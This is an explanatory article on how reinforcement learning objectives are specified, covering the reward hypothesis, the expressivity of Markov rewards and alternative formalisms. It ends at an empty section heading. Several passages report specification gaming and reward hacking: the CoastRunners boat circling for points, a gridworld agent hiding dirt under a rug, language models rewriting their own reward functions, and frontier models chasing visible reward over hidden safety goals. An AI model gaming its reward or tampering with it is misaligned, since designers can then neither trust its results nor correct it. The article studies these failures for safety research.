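# How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives: Rewards, Constraints, Preferences and Their Consequences for Safety

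## Reward, objective and intended goal: what the words mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, training makes the program more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists successes of the method, including programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker and programs that control the plasma in fusion reactors. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach large language models mathematics and programming.

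The designers of a reinforcement learning program want a particular outcome, such as a won game or a clean floor. Training uses only numerical rewards, not the goal itself, and favours any behaviour that raises them, including behaviour the designers didn't intend. Specifying an objective means choosing the rewards, or some other formal substitute for the goal, so that a program that scores well also does what its designers wanted.

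### The loop and the return

The standard description of reinforcement learning comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network.

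One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is its battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. Three cans followed by a rescue therefore add up to 0, the same as no cans and no rescue, though the people in the office might not consider those outcomes equally good.

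The adding up matters, because the agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, and not just the next reward. Usually the sum is discounted, so that later rewards count less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. In tasks with a natural end, such as games, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

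Chance usually plays a part, in the environment and often in the policy too, so the objective is an average. The expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | the agent follows π ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that makes J as large as possible.

The objective J ranks all policies from best to worst, and a single reward has meaning only through its effect on that ranking. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until one ties it to preferences about behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking also depends on the discount, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) derives it from both the reward function and the discount.

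It is easy to choose rewards that look right individually but rank outcomes in the wrong order. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that receives 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of 3, so it ranks above a car that stays parked, which has a return of 0.

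Suppose the designer fixes this by giving 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The three outcomes are now in the right order, but the reward function can still favour a policy that people would reject. A policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, yet hardly anyone would accept a car that crashes that often. Knox therefore requires an aligned reward function to rank gambles over outcomes, and not only single outcomes, as the human stakeholder would.

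### Four meanings of "goal"

People may mean any of four things by an agent's "goal", and much of the confusion in this field comes from switching between them.

The intended goal is what the designers want to happen in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the formal object they give the training process to stand for that goal. It can be a reward function, a set of constraints, or a model fitted to human judgements. The received reward is what the agent actually gets at each step, from code, hardware or a person. The learned goal is whatever the trained agent steers towards, as its choices in new situations show.

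Earlier work makes parts of this division. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrows Ortega and Maini's distinction between the "ideal specification" the designer had in mind and the "design specification" the designer implemented. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which maximises a signal. Usage varies, though, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward.

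Something can go wrong at every step from one of these to the next.

A specification can differ from the intended goal because the designer rewards the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They advise that reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A designer can also leave something out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, describes a robot that has to move a box from one place to another. Its owners would also like it not to smash a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people, but a reward based only on moving the box doesn't penalize any of these.

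In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind, and the same reward can produce bad behaviour in situations they didn't anticipate, such as new terrain. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context in which the designer wrote it.

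The step from the specification to the delivered reward gets less attention, perhaps because the textbook theory assumes it away. Sutton and Barto define the computation of reward as external to the agent, which cannot change it at will. In practice, however, a reward function runs on a computer or in the head of a person who gives scores. Sensors break and code has bugs. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent acting in the world might also interfere with the computer or the person, which is called reward tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that language models that researchers had trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under 1% of cases.

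Finally, an agent can receive the right rewards and still behave wrongly. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee finding the best policy, so a correct reward function may fail to produce the behaviour it describes, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Training can also succeed without settling which goal the agent has learned to pursue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to fetch a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to that spot. The report calls this "goal misgeneralisation" and distinguishes it from "goal misspecification", where the goal people supplied was already an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted.

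An agent can do well by a measure without having that measure as its goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a calculator's square-root function. It does very well by the standard of giving accurate square roots, but its program contains no representation of that standard, which people apply from outside.

### The boat race

The best-known mismatch between an intended goal and its specification appears in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on video games with its Universe software, including CoastRunners, a boat race. Most players understand that the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course.

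Clark and Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

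In terms of the four meanings, the intended goal was to finish the race, and the specification was the game's score. The delivered reward matched the specification exactly. The learning also worked, since it found a way to score more than completing the course allows. The failure came entirely from using the score as a proxy, a specification that only approximates the intended goal.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the case as one of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. The wrong kind of shaping can change which policy is best, and here it did. The label fits a little loosely, since the targets were already part of the game and OpenAI had not added them as a hint. For human players the score was probably a decent measure of racing, because nearly all of them wanted to finish anyway. The agent had no such wish, so its score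 was not a good measure of how well it raced.

Krakovna and colleagues also give the usual definition of specification gaming, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most writers treat "reward hacking" as a near-synonym, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves that term for exploits that a model learns during training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. Whether an instance counts as a fault depends on what one wanted, so the boat in the lagoon is a success to someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

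Researchers still use the boat race in experiments ten years later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a version on a 5 × 5 grid, which *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore gain 1 point every two moves by stepping off a tile and back on again, without ever going round the track. The 2026 experiments start from well-behaved agents, which had to be trained on a hidden true score because agents given only the visible reward discover this trick by themselves.

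More capable systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier language models on the safety gridworlds and found that the models systematically collected high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden safety objectives. They did this without any training on the tasks, whereas the boat-racing agent found its lagoon through training.

### A cleaning robot with three policies

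The boat race has one fault and one exploit. Comparing ways to write an objective is easier with a slightly more complex example, and the traditional one is a cleaning robot. In 1995 Russell and Norvig warned in a footnote that a clever vacuuming agent measured by the amount of dirt it collects will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They also saw why someone might use such a poor measure, since weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) added the other classic worry, that a robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

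Suppose a robot works one shift in a building, and its designers give it a reward of 1 each time it picks up dirt. They want clean rooms and an average of no more than 0.1 broken vases per shift. The robot can learn only three policies. Under Careful, it works around the vases. Under Fast, it takes the shortest path and sometimes hits one. Under Sham, it stays in roughly the same place, dumping dirt and picking it up again.

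| Policy | Pick-ups per shift | Rooms cleaned | Broken vases (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Sham | 12 | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 1 the return is the number of pick-ups, so J(Careful) = 6, J(Fast) = 10 and J(Sham) = 12. An algorithm that perfectly maximises J will produce Sham. The designers would choose Careful, which has the lowest return of the three, because Fast breaks five times as many vases as they can accept and Sham leaves the building dirty.

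The reward has two mistakes. It counts pick-ups, although the designers care about clean rooms, and it leaves out the vases. If we correct only the count, by giving a reward of 1 for each room that is clean at the end of the shift, the returns become 6, 10 and 1. Sham now has the lowest return and Fast the highest, so the robot learns Fast.

The three policies are invented, but a trained agent has behaved much like Sham. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and a sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty. After 500 practice episodes with the sensor's count as its reward, the agent reached a count of 23 out of 24. It had covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin.

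The count somewhat overstates the agent's success, since 20 squares are clean before it moves. This case also differs from Sham in that cheating earns barely more than honest work, whereas a reward for each pick-up clearly favors cheating. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts; the one that hides dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and the honest one 23.9. Hiding dirt takes a single action, while an honest delivery takes a chain of moves that random exploration seldom completes, so the agent settled on hiding dirt. The result, which comes from one fixed layout, therefore partly reflects how agents learn and not only which behavior the reward scores highest.

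Osei's sensor also shows that the difference between a bad specification and a badly delivered reward can depend on what the designers wrote down. If they specified "squares that do not look dirty", the rug is an exploit of the specification. If they specified "clean squares" and used the sensor only to measure them, the same rug corrupts the measurement.

### Two disputes

Almost everyone accepts that Sham is a failure, but they disagree about what kind of failure it is and where to look for a remedy. Researchers in the field are also divided. *Finding the Frame* (2024), a workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), invited researchers to rethink goals, values and rewards, and it met again in August 2026.

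Researchers disagree about what reward is. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. On that view, the cleaning robot's designers stated their goal badly and should state it better. Others reply that reward is only a signal that shapes the agent during training, and that even a perfectly written reward does not determine what the trained robot will pursue.

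The other dispute is about the form an objective should take. The designers could subtract a penalty from the reward for each broken vase. They could keep the limit of 0.1 as a separate constraint that cleaning more rooms cannot offset. Or they could show people recordings of the robot at work and fit a reward to their choices. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of writing an objective and found none that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques.

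## The view that reward can state any goal

Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. If it is right, any goal the designers of a system have can be expressed as a reward function, and an agent that maximised expected return under that function would be pursuing exactly that goal.

It is easy to find better reward values for the cleaning robot. Suppose its designers give the robot a reward of 1 for each room that is clean at the end of the shift and subtract a penalty p for each broken vase. Careful then gets 6, Sham gets 1 and Fast gets 10 − 0.5p on average, so Careful ranks first whenever p is above 8.

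### Why one number appeals

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that a single reward number can combine several objectives with weights, trade off the present against the future, and reflect a preference for or against risk. The number can also come from a person, through a thumbs-up button or a survey, so it can cover goals that people can recognise but nobody knows how to define.

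Reward suits general-purpose algorithms because the same algorithm can maximise a number whatever that number stands for. Researchers working on the game of Go used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. The program AlphaZero replaced these objectives with a single reward, which was 0 until the last move and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody had rewarded either directly. The same method then learned chess and shogi.

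There is also a computational reason. If each reward depends only on the latest step, the value of being in a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Dynamic programming uses this relation to work backwards from later states to earlier ones, without tracking how the agent reached them. Researchers call this kind of reward a Markov reward, and most of the argument about the hypothesis concerns what Markov rewards can express.

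Writing a reward also forces designers to state their trade-offs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, so someone must decide how much delay a given reduction in crash risk is worth. The cleaning robot's penalty of 8 likewise makes a vase worth eight clean rooms. Any policy the robot follows trades rooms against vases at some rate, and people can at least inspect and argue about a written rate, even if it looks crude.

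Silver and colleagues also defend a bolder claim, which they warn against confusing with Sutton's. They hypothesise that intelligence, including abilities such as perception, planning and language, arises because it helps an agent maximise reward in a rich environment. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and to encourage small children to make less mess. Either claim could be true without the other. They expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. If they are right, an agent with a slightly wrong reward could be just as capable as one with the right reward.

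### When a goal fits into a reward

Proving or refuting the claim that reward can state any goal requires a definition of a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats a goal as a preference relation over histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some moment. Most environments involve chance, so the relation must also rank lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of ten clean rooms and a 10% chance of a broken vase. The relation ranks every conceivable history regardless of the environment, which limits only the histories the agent can bring about. Someone prefers policy A to policy B if, from some time onwards, they always prefer the lottery over histories that A produces to the one that B produces.

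Given this definition, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards under five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to define rational preferences.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference means being equally happy with either option, such as an apple or a banana, so a person who has no view violates completeness. This requirement is more demanding than it looks. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison, and ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

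Transitivity rules out cycles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Independence means that adding the same third possibility to both options leaves a preference unchanged. For example, suppose one coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and a second coin with the same bias gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, independence requires you to prefer the first coin, however likely the chocolate is.

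Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a shift in which the robot cleans ten rooms, B is a shift in which it cleans six, and C is a shift in which it injures someone. Designers who prefer B to every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C, violate this axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function u represents them. The function gives each history a number, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. From there it is a short step to a reward. Define the reward for a new step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

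r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history, t is the new step (one observation and one action), and h·t is the history with t added at the end. Summing these rewards cancels everything except the utility of the complete history. So the four axioms already guarantee a reward function, but in general the reward depends on everything that has happened so far. Computing it may require a perfect memory of the past, which no real agent or designer has.

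The fifth axiom makes the memory unnecessary. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls it temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step t and any two lotteries A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means A with the step t placed in front of it, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and γ(t) is 0.9, the gap of 4 between them becomes 3.6 once the same step precedes both. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't enlarge it or turn it round.

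We can also state the axiom without utilities, as a choice between two fair coin flips. Let the step t be a minute of waiting, with γ(t) = 1. The first flip leads to either a good shift after the wait or a bad shift immediately. The second leads to either a bad shift after the wait or a good shift immediately. Both involve the wait half the time, and the axiom requires indifference between them, so it must not matter which shift the wait delays.

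A Markov reward follows in two lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. If B in the equation above is the empty history and A is any history h, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the ordinary discounted return if γ is the same at every step. By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with some discount for each step, represents them. The preferences determine the reward up to a change of scale, and an efficient algorithm can construct it from them.

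The fifth axiom excludes some rational preferences. Suppose the cleaning robot has two equally important rooms to vacuum, and its observations don't reveal whether a room is already clean. If it hasn't vacuumed either room yet, vacuuming room A is as good as vacuuming room B, so the gap between them is 0. If "vacuum room A" is added before both options, the axiom requires the gap to stay at 0, but the designers clearly prefer cleaning both rooms to cleaning room A twice. This preference breaks the axiom because the value of a step depends on something that the description of the step leaves out.

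The theorem so far treats the goal as the agent's own, with rewards the agent could compute from its observations. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls such goals subjective. A robot's designers usually have goals for the robot, and they may see more than it does. For these objective goals, the theorem still holds with histories of the designers' observations in place of the agent's. Designers who can see a broken vase can therefore penalise the robot for breaking it even if the robot's camera never shows the damage, though the robot may then struggle to learn what it did wrong.

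Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's behaviour departs from these axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* argues that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit, so people can act inconsistently while having a consistent goal. This defends the theorem, but it is less help to a designer who has only people's inconsistent choices as evidence of their goals.

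### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), published two years before the theorem. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and must convey it to Bob, a learning agent, through a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that policies produce). They prove that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

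One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward ranks these four above all the rest, because the reward for moving left in one square can't depend on which way the robot moves in other squares.

A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between two halls, whatever it does there, and in each hall it can either mop or vacuum. The owner wants exactly one hall mopped, so that people can always cross the other with dry feet, and doesn't mind which. The robot's state is only the hall it is in.

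Call mopping action 1 and vacuuming action 2, and let V₁₂ be the expected return of the policy that mops the first hall and vacuums the second. The acceptable policies are then 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. Let m₁ and v₁ be the rewards for mopping and vacuuming in the first hall, and m₂ and v₂ the rewards in the second. The robot's actions don't affect where it goes next, so the discounted number of visits to each hall is the same under every policy. Call these numbers w₁ and w₂. Then

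V₁₂ = w₁m₁ + w₂v₂
V₂₁ = w₁v₁ + w₂m₂
V₁₁ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂
V₂₂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

Adding the first two lines gives the same four terms as adding the last two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 for mopping the first hall, 1 for vacuuming the second, and 0 otherwise. With both weights equal to 1, policy 12 gets a total of 2, but policy 21, which the owner finds equally acceptable, gets 0, less than either of the policies she wanted to rule out.

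Such cases are common among tasks in general. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, 200 sets at a time. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This is weaker evidence about the tasks people care about, since people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random.

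Some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markov reward only because the requirement is too strict. Suppose the owner of the two halls would accept any policy except vacuuming both. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies exactly equal and rank the fourth lower. But if all three only need to rank above the fourth, rewarding mopping more than vacuuming in each hall is enough. The exactly-one-hall task fails even under this looser requirement.

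If Alice knows a finite environment completely, she can use algorithms from Abel and colleagues that either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. Their running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm for acceptable policies compares each of them with the policies that differ from it by a single action, then solves a set of linear inequalities that express the required differences in return.

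However, the same paper proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments while no single reward works in both. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even if one exists for each building the robot might enter.

### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all of this mathematics. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* traces each type of counterexample to a violation of one of its conditions, and the two-hall case violates the fifth axiom. The owner prefers vacuuming for the second hall if the first was mopped, and mopping if the first was vacuumed. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it, so no discount can fit both preferences.

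Abel and colleagues also describe a different type of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Alice accepts one policy and rejects the other, but no reward can separate them because they always produce the same events. Her preference violates the assumption in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that people compare policies by the histories they produce. The defence seems right here, because a designer who cares about what happens has no reason to distinguish two policies that never behave differently. Someone who fears that the robot will one day reach that state does have a reason, but that person disagrees with the model of the environment.

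The owner can solve the two-hall problem by expanding the state to record what the robot did in the previous hall as well as where it is now. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for vacuuming after mopping or mopping after vacuuming, and 0 for doing the same thing twice in a row. This reward depends only on the latest step, since that step now contains the missing information. Expanding the state also helps the robot on the grid, if its state includes the direction it chose first, and the robot with two rooms to vacuum, if its state includes a list of the clean ones.

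This reply is correct, but it changes what the hypothesis claims. If the state contains the whole history, every reward is Markov, so every goal that satisfies the first four axioms has a Markov reward. But the number of possible histories grows too quickly for an agent to learn the value of each one separately. A robot with two possible actions has 1,024 possible sequences of actions after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. Abel and colleagues give this difficulty as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on the entire past. The designer therefore needs a short record of what matters about the past, and finding it is part of specifying the objective. If the record omits the list of clean rooms, no adjustment of the reward values can make up for it.

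### Goals that more memory does not rescue

The richer state helps only with the fifth axiom, and some goals conflict with the first four. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three families of goals: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent can do and not only what it does. For each family, the paper identifies the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal, and most of the goals do not meet them.

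This can be consistent with Silver and colleagues' claim that a reward can represent risk-averse utilities, because there is more than one form of risk aversion. Designers who value each additional clean room less than the one before will prefer five clean rooms for certain to an even chance of none or ten, and they satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A Markov reward can express this preference if the state keeps a running total of clean rooms.

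Other designers may dislike variability and rank policies by the average return minus a penalty on its variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes a simple case in which an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, the first policy scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent must remember its first reward to follow the best policy.

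*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes this case to the fifth axiom too, and a designer can reward the right choice if the state includes the first reward. But the ranking as a whole still violates independence, which the theory requires, however much of the past the state records. With the same penalty, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. A person with this objective would therefore choose a certain 0 over a coin flip that gives either 0 or something better.

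Goals with several objectives can fail in a similar way. The designers who refuse any risk of injury, however many clean rooms they could gain, put one objective strictly above another, so they have no break-even point, which continuity requires. Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions instead of one. Objectives with hard limits, such as the limit of 0.1 broken vases per shift, can violate both independence and continuity.

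People can respond to such conflicts by changing the goal or by changing the notation used to express it. A defender of reward will say that someone who prefers a guaranteed 0 to a chance of 1 should reconsider, which is reasonable for the variance penalty. The argument is less persuasive for injuries, where many people would stand by their refusal to say how much gain would justify an injury. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask anyone who writes a Markov reward to check whether the goal should obey the five axioms that such a reward imposes, but they don't ask researchers to abandon reward.

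### Seventeen notations compared

If reward can't express every goal, another formalism might. Subramani and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing 17 formalisms, treating a goal as a ranking of policies. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They proved whether this relation holds for every pair, in both directions. The result is a partial order, since in many pairs neither formalism is at least as expressive as the other.

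Five of the formalisms each express something that the other four cannot.

- Linear temporal logic states goals as formulas about what happens over time, such as "the robot never breaks a vase". Imagine a robot that runs forever. If it has even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase on each shift, it will almost certainly break one eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula drops from 1 to 0. Markov rewards can't reproduce such jumps, since a tiny change in a policy changes its discounted return only slightly. On the other hand, a formula is either true or false. In a world without chance it could separate Careful from the other two policies, but it couldn't also rank Fast above Sham.
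- Limit average reward counts the average reward per step in the long run. It ignores anything that happens only during a finite opening period, so a robot that smashed every vase on its first day and then behaved perfectly would lose nothing.
- Reward machines extend Markov rewards with a small memory, which records a limited number of facts about the past. They can express everything that a Markov reward can, and they could handle the two halls.
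- Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a further function to the expected return. With a threshold as the function, a designer can ask for an average of at most 0.1 broken vases and be indifferent to any improvement beyond that.
- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities. A designer could use it to ask for a security robot that varies its route unpredictably, which no ranking of individual routes would capture.

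More expressive formalisms exist, but they are hard for designers to use. A designer could rank all policies directly, but even a small environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Another option is to define the objective as an arbitrary function of the expected returns from several reward functions. Its full expressive power requires a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 of them in the same environment. No designer could write an arbitrary function of 40,000 returns, and no current method could optimise one.

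Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. They proved the comparisons of expressivity, for policies that depend only on the current state and for a constant discount, but they didn't measure how hard each formalism is to optimise. There may also be useful compromises. Abel and Ho list constrained and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward and still compatible with dynamic programming. They put average reward in the same class, but Subramani and colleagues proved that Markov rewards and limit average rewards can each express some rankings that the other cannot.

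### Reward as notation

Because there are so many notations, it helps to distinguish a notation from what it means. Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank behaviour identically. The expressivity of a notation, like that of a language, is the range of meanings it can express.

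In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out which kinds of reward shaping never change the best policy. The extra reward for a step must be the difference between two values, one for the state the agent enters and one for the state it leaves. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards herself only for improvements, her best plan is to get slower and then faster again, over and over. To prevent this, she must also penalize herself for each slower day.

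Sham exploits the same flaw. The reward adds 1 for each load the robot picks up but subtracts nothing when the robot dumps it. If the designers subtract 1 for each load returned to the floor, picking up a load and dumping it earns nothing. Sham puts back eleven of its twelve loads, so its return falls from 12 to 1, which matches the one room it cleans.

Two notations can have the same meaning but differ in usefulness. Abel and Ho note that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are much the same goal, but the second is a better starting point for planning because one can begin by thinking of a dish. They suggest that researchers have favoured discounted sums of Markov rewards at least partly because these are easy to compute with. That convenience doesn't support the reward hypothesis, because a notation can be easy to compute with and still be unable to express some goals.

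They also give a reason for having a notation for goals. Suppose a rat has two goals. One is to get a large piece of cheese and, on the way, a small blue piece to one side. The other is to get the same large piece and, on the way, a small pink piece to the other side. If the rat averages the best routes for the two goals, it walks straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. If it combines the goals before working out a route, it gets all three. Designers who want to combine several wishes therefore have to combine the goals rather than the behaviours, and adding rewards is one simple way to do that.

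### Wrong numbers and wrong discounts

Designers who treat reward as a statement of the goal can check whether it ranks the policies correctly. For the cleaning robot, Fast ranks first by 6.5 to 6 when the penalty is 7 per vase, but falls behind by 5.5 to 6 when the penalty is 9. Designers have to work out the ranking to see that 7 is too low.

Abel and colleagues found a similar gap in a classic test environment, a grid of 4 × 3 squares with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The usual reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. The researchers chose two extremely cautious policies as the acceptable ones and used their algorithm to compute a reward that makes exactly those two the best. Agents that learned from the computed reward soon followed one of the two policies, while agents that learned from the usual reward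 settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward leads to a somewhat different level of caution around the fire from the one the researchers had specified, which doesn't make it faulty in general.

The discount factor, γ, deserves the same scrutiny, although it looks like a technical setting. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the designer chooses it and that it is not part of the environment. They add that two agents with different discounts may learn different policies from identical rewards. They imagine an agent that collects gold nuggets of various sizes at various distances. Suppose it has time to collect only one of two nuggets, either one worth 1 that it can reach on the second step or one worth 3 that it can reach on the fifteenth. With γ = 0.9, the near nugget contributes 0.9 to the return and the far one 3 × 0.9¹⁴,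 or about 0.69, so the agent takes the small one. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.99 and about 2.61, so it takes the large one.

In the Markov Reward Theorem, the discount γ is part of the goal because the preferences determine it. In ordinary practice, developers have to fix γ before training, and users can't easily see what difference it made. Vamplew and colleagues propose training a set of policies for a range of discounts and letting users compare the resulting behaviour before they choose, since it is much easier to choose between behaviours than to name the right value of γ.

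These checks all concern the ranking that a specification produces. The theory does not cover what happens to the agent during training. Abel and colleagues distinguish two uses of reward, defining the task and leaving a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn it, and study only the first. Silver and colleagues focus on the problem an agent has to solve and leave aside the nature of the agent. A designer can therefore prove that a reward function ranks Careful first without knowing whether training will find Careful, or what goal a robot that has learned to behave carefully in one building will pursue in the next.

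## The view that reward is a training signal and not a goal

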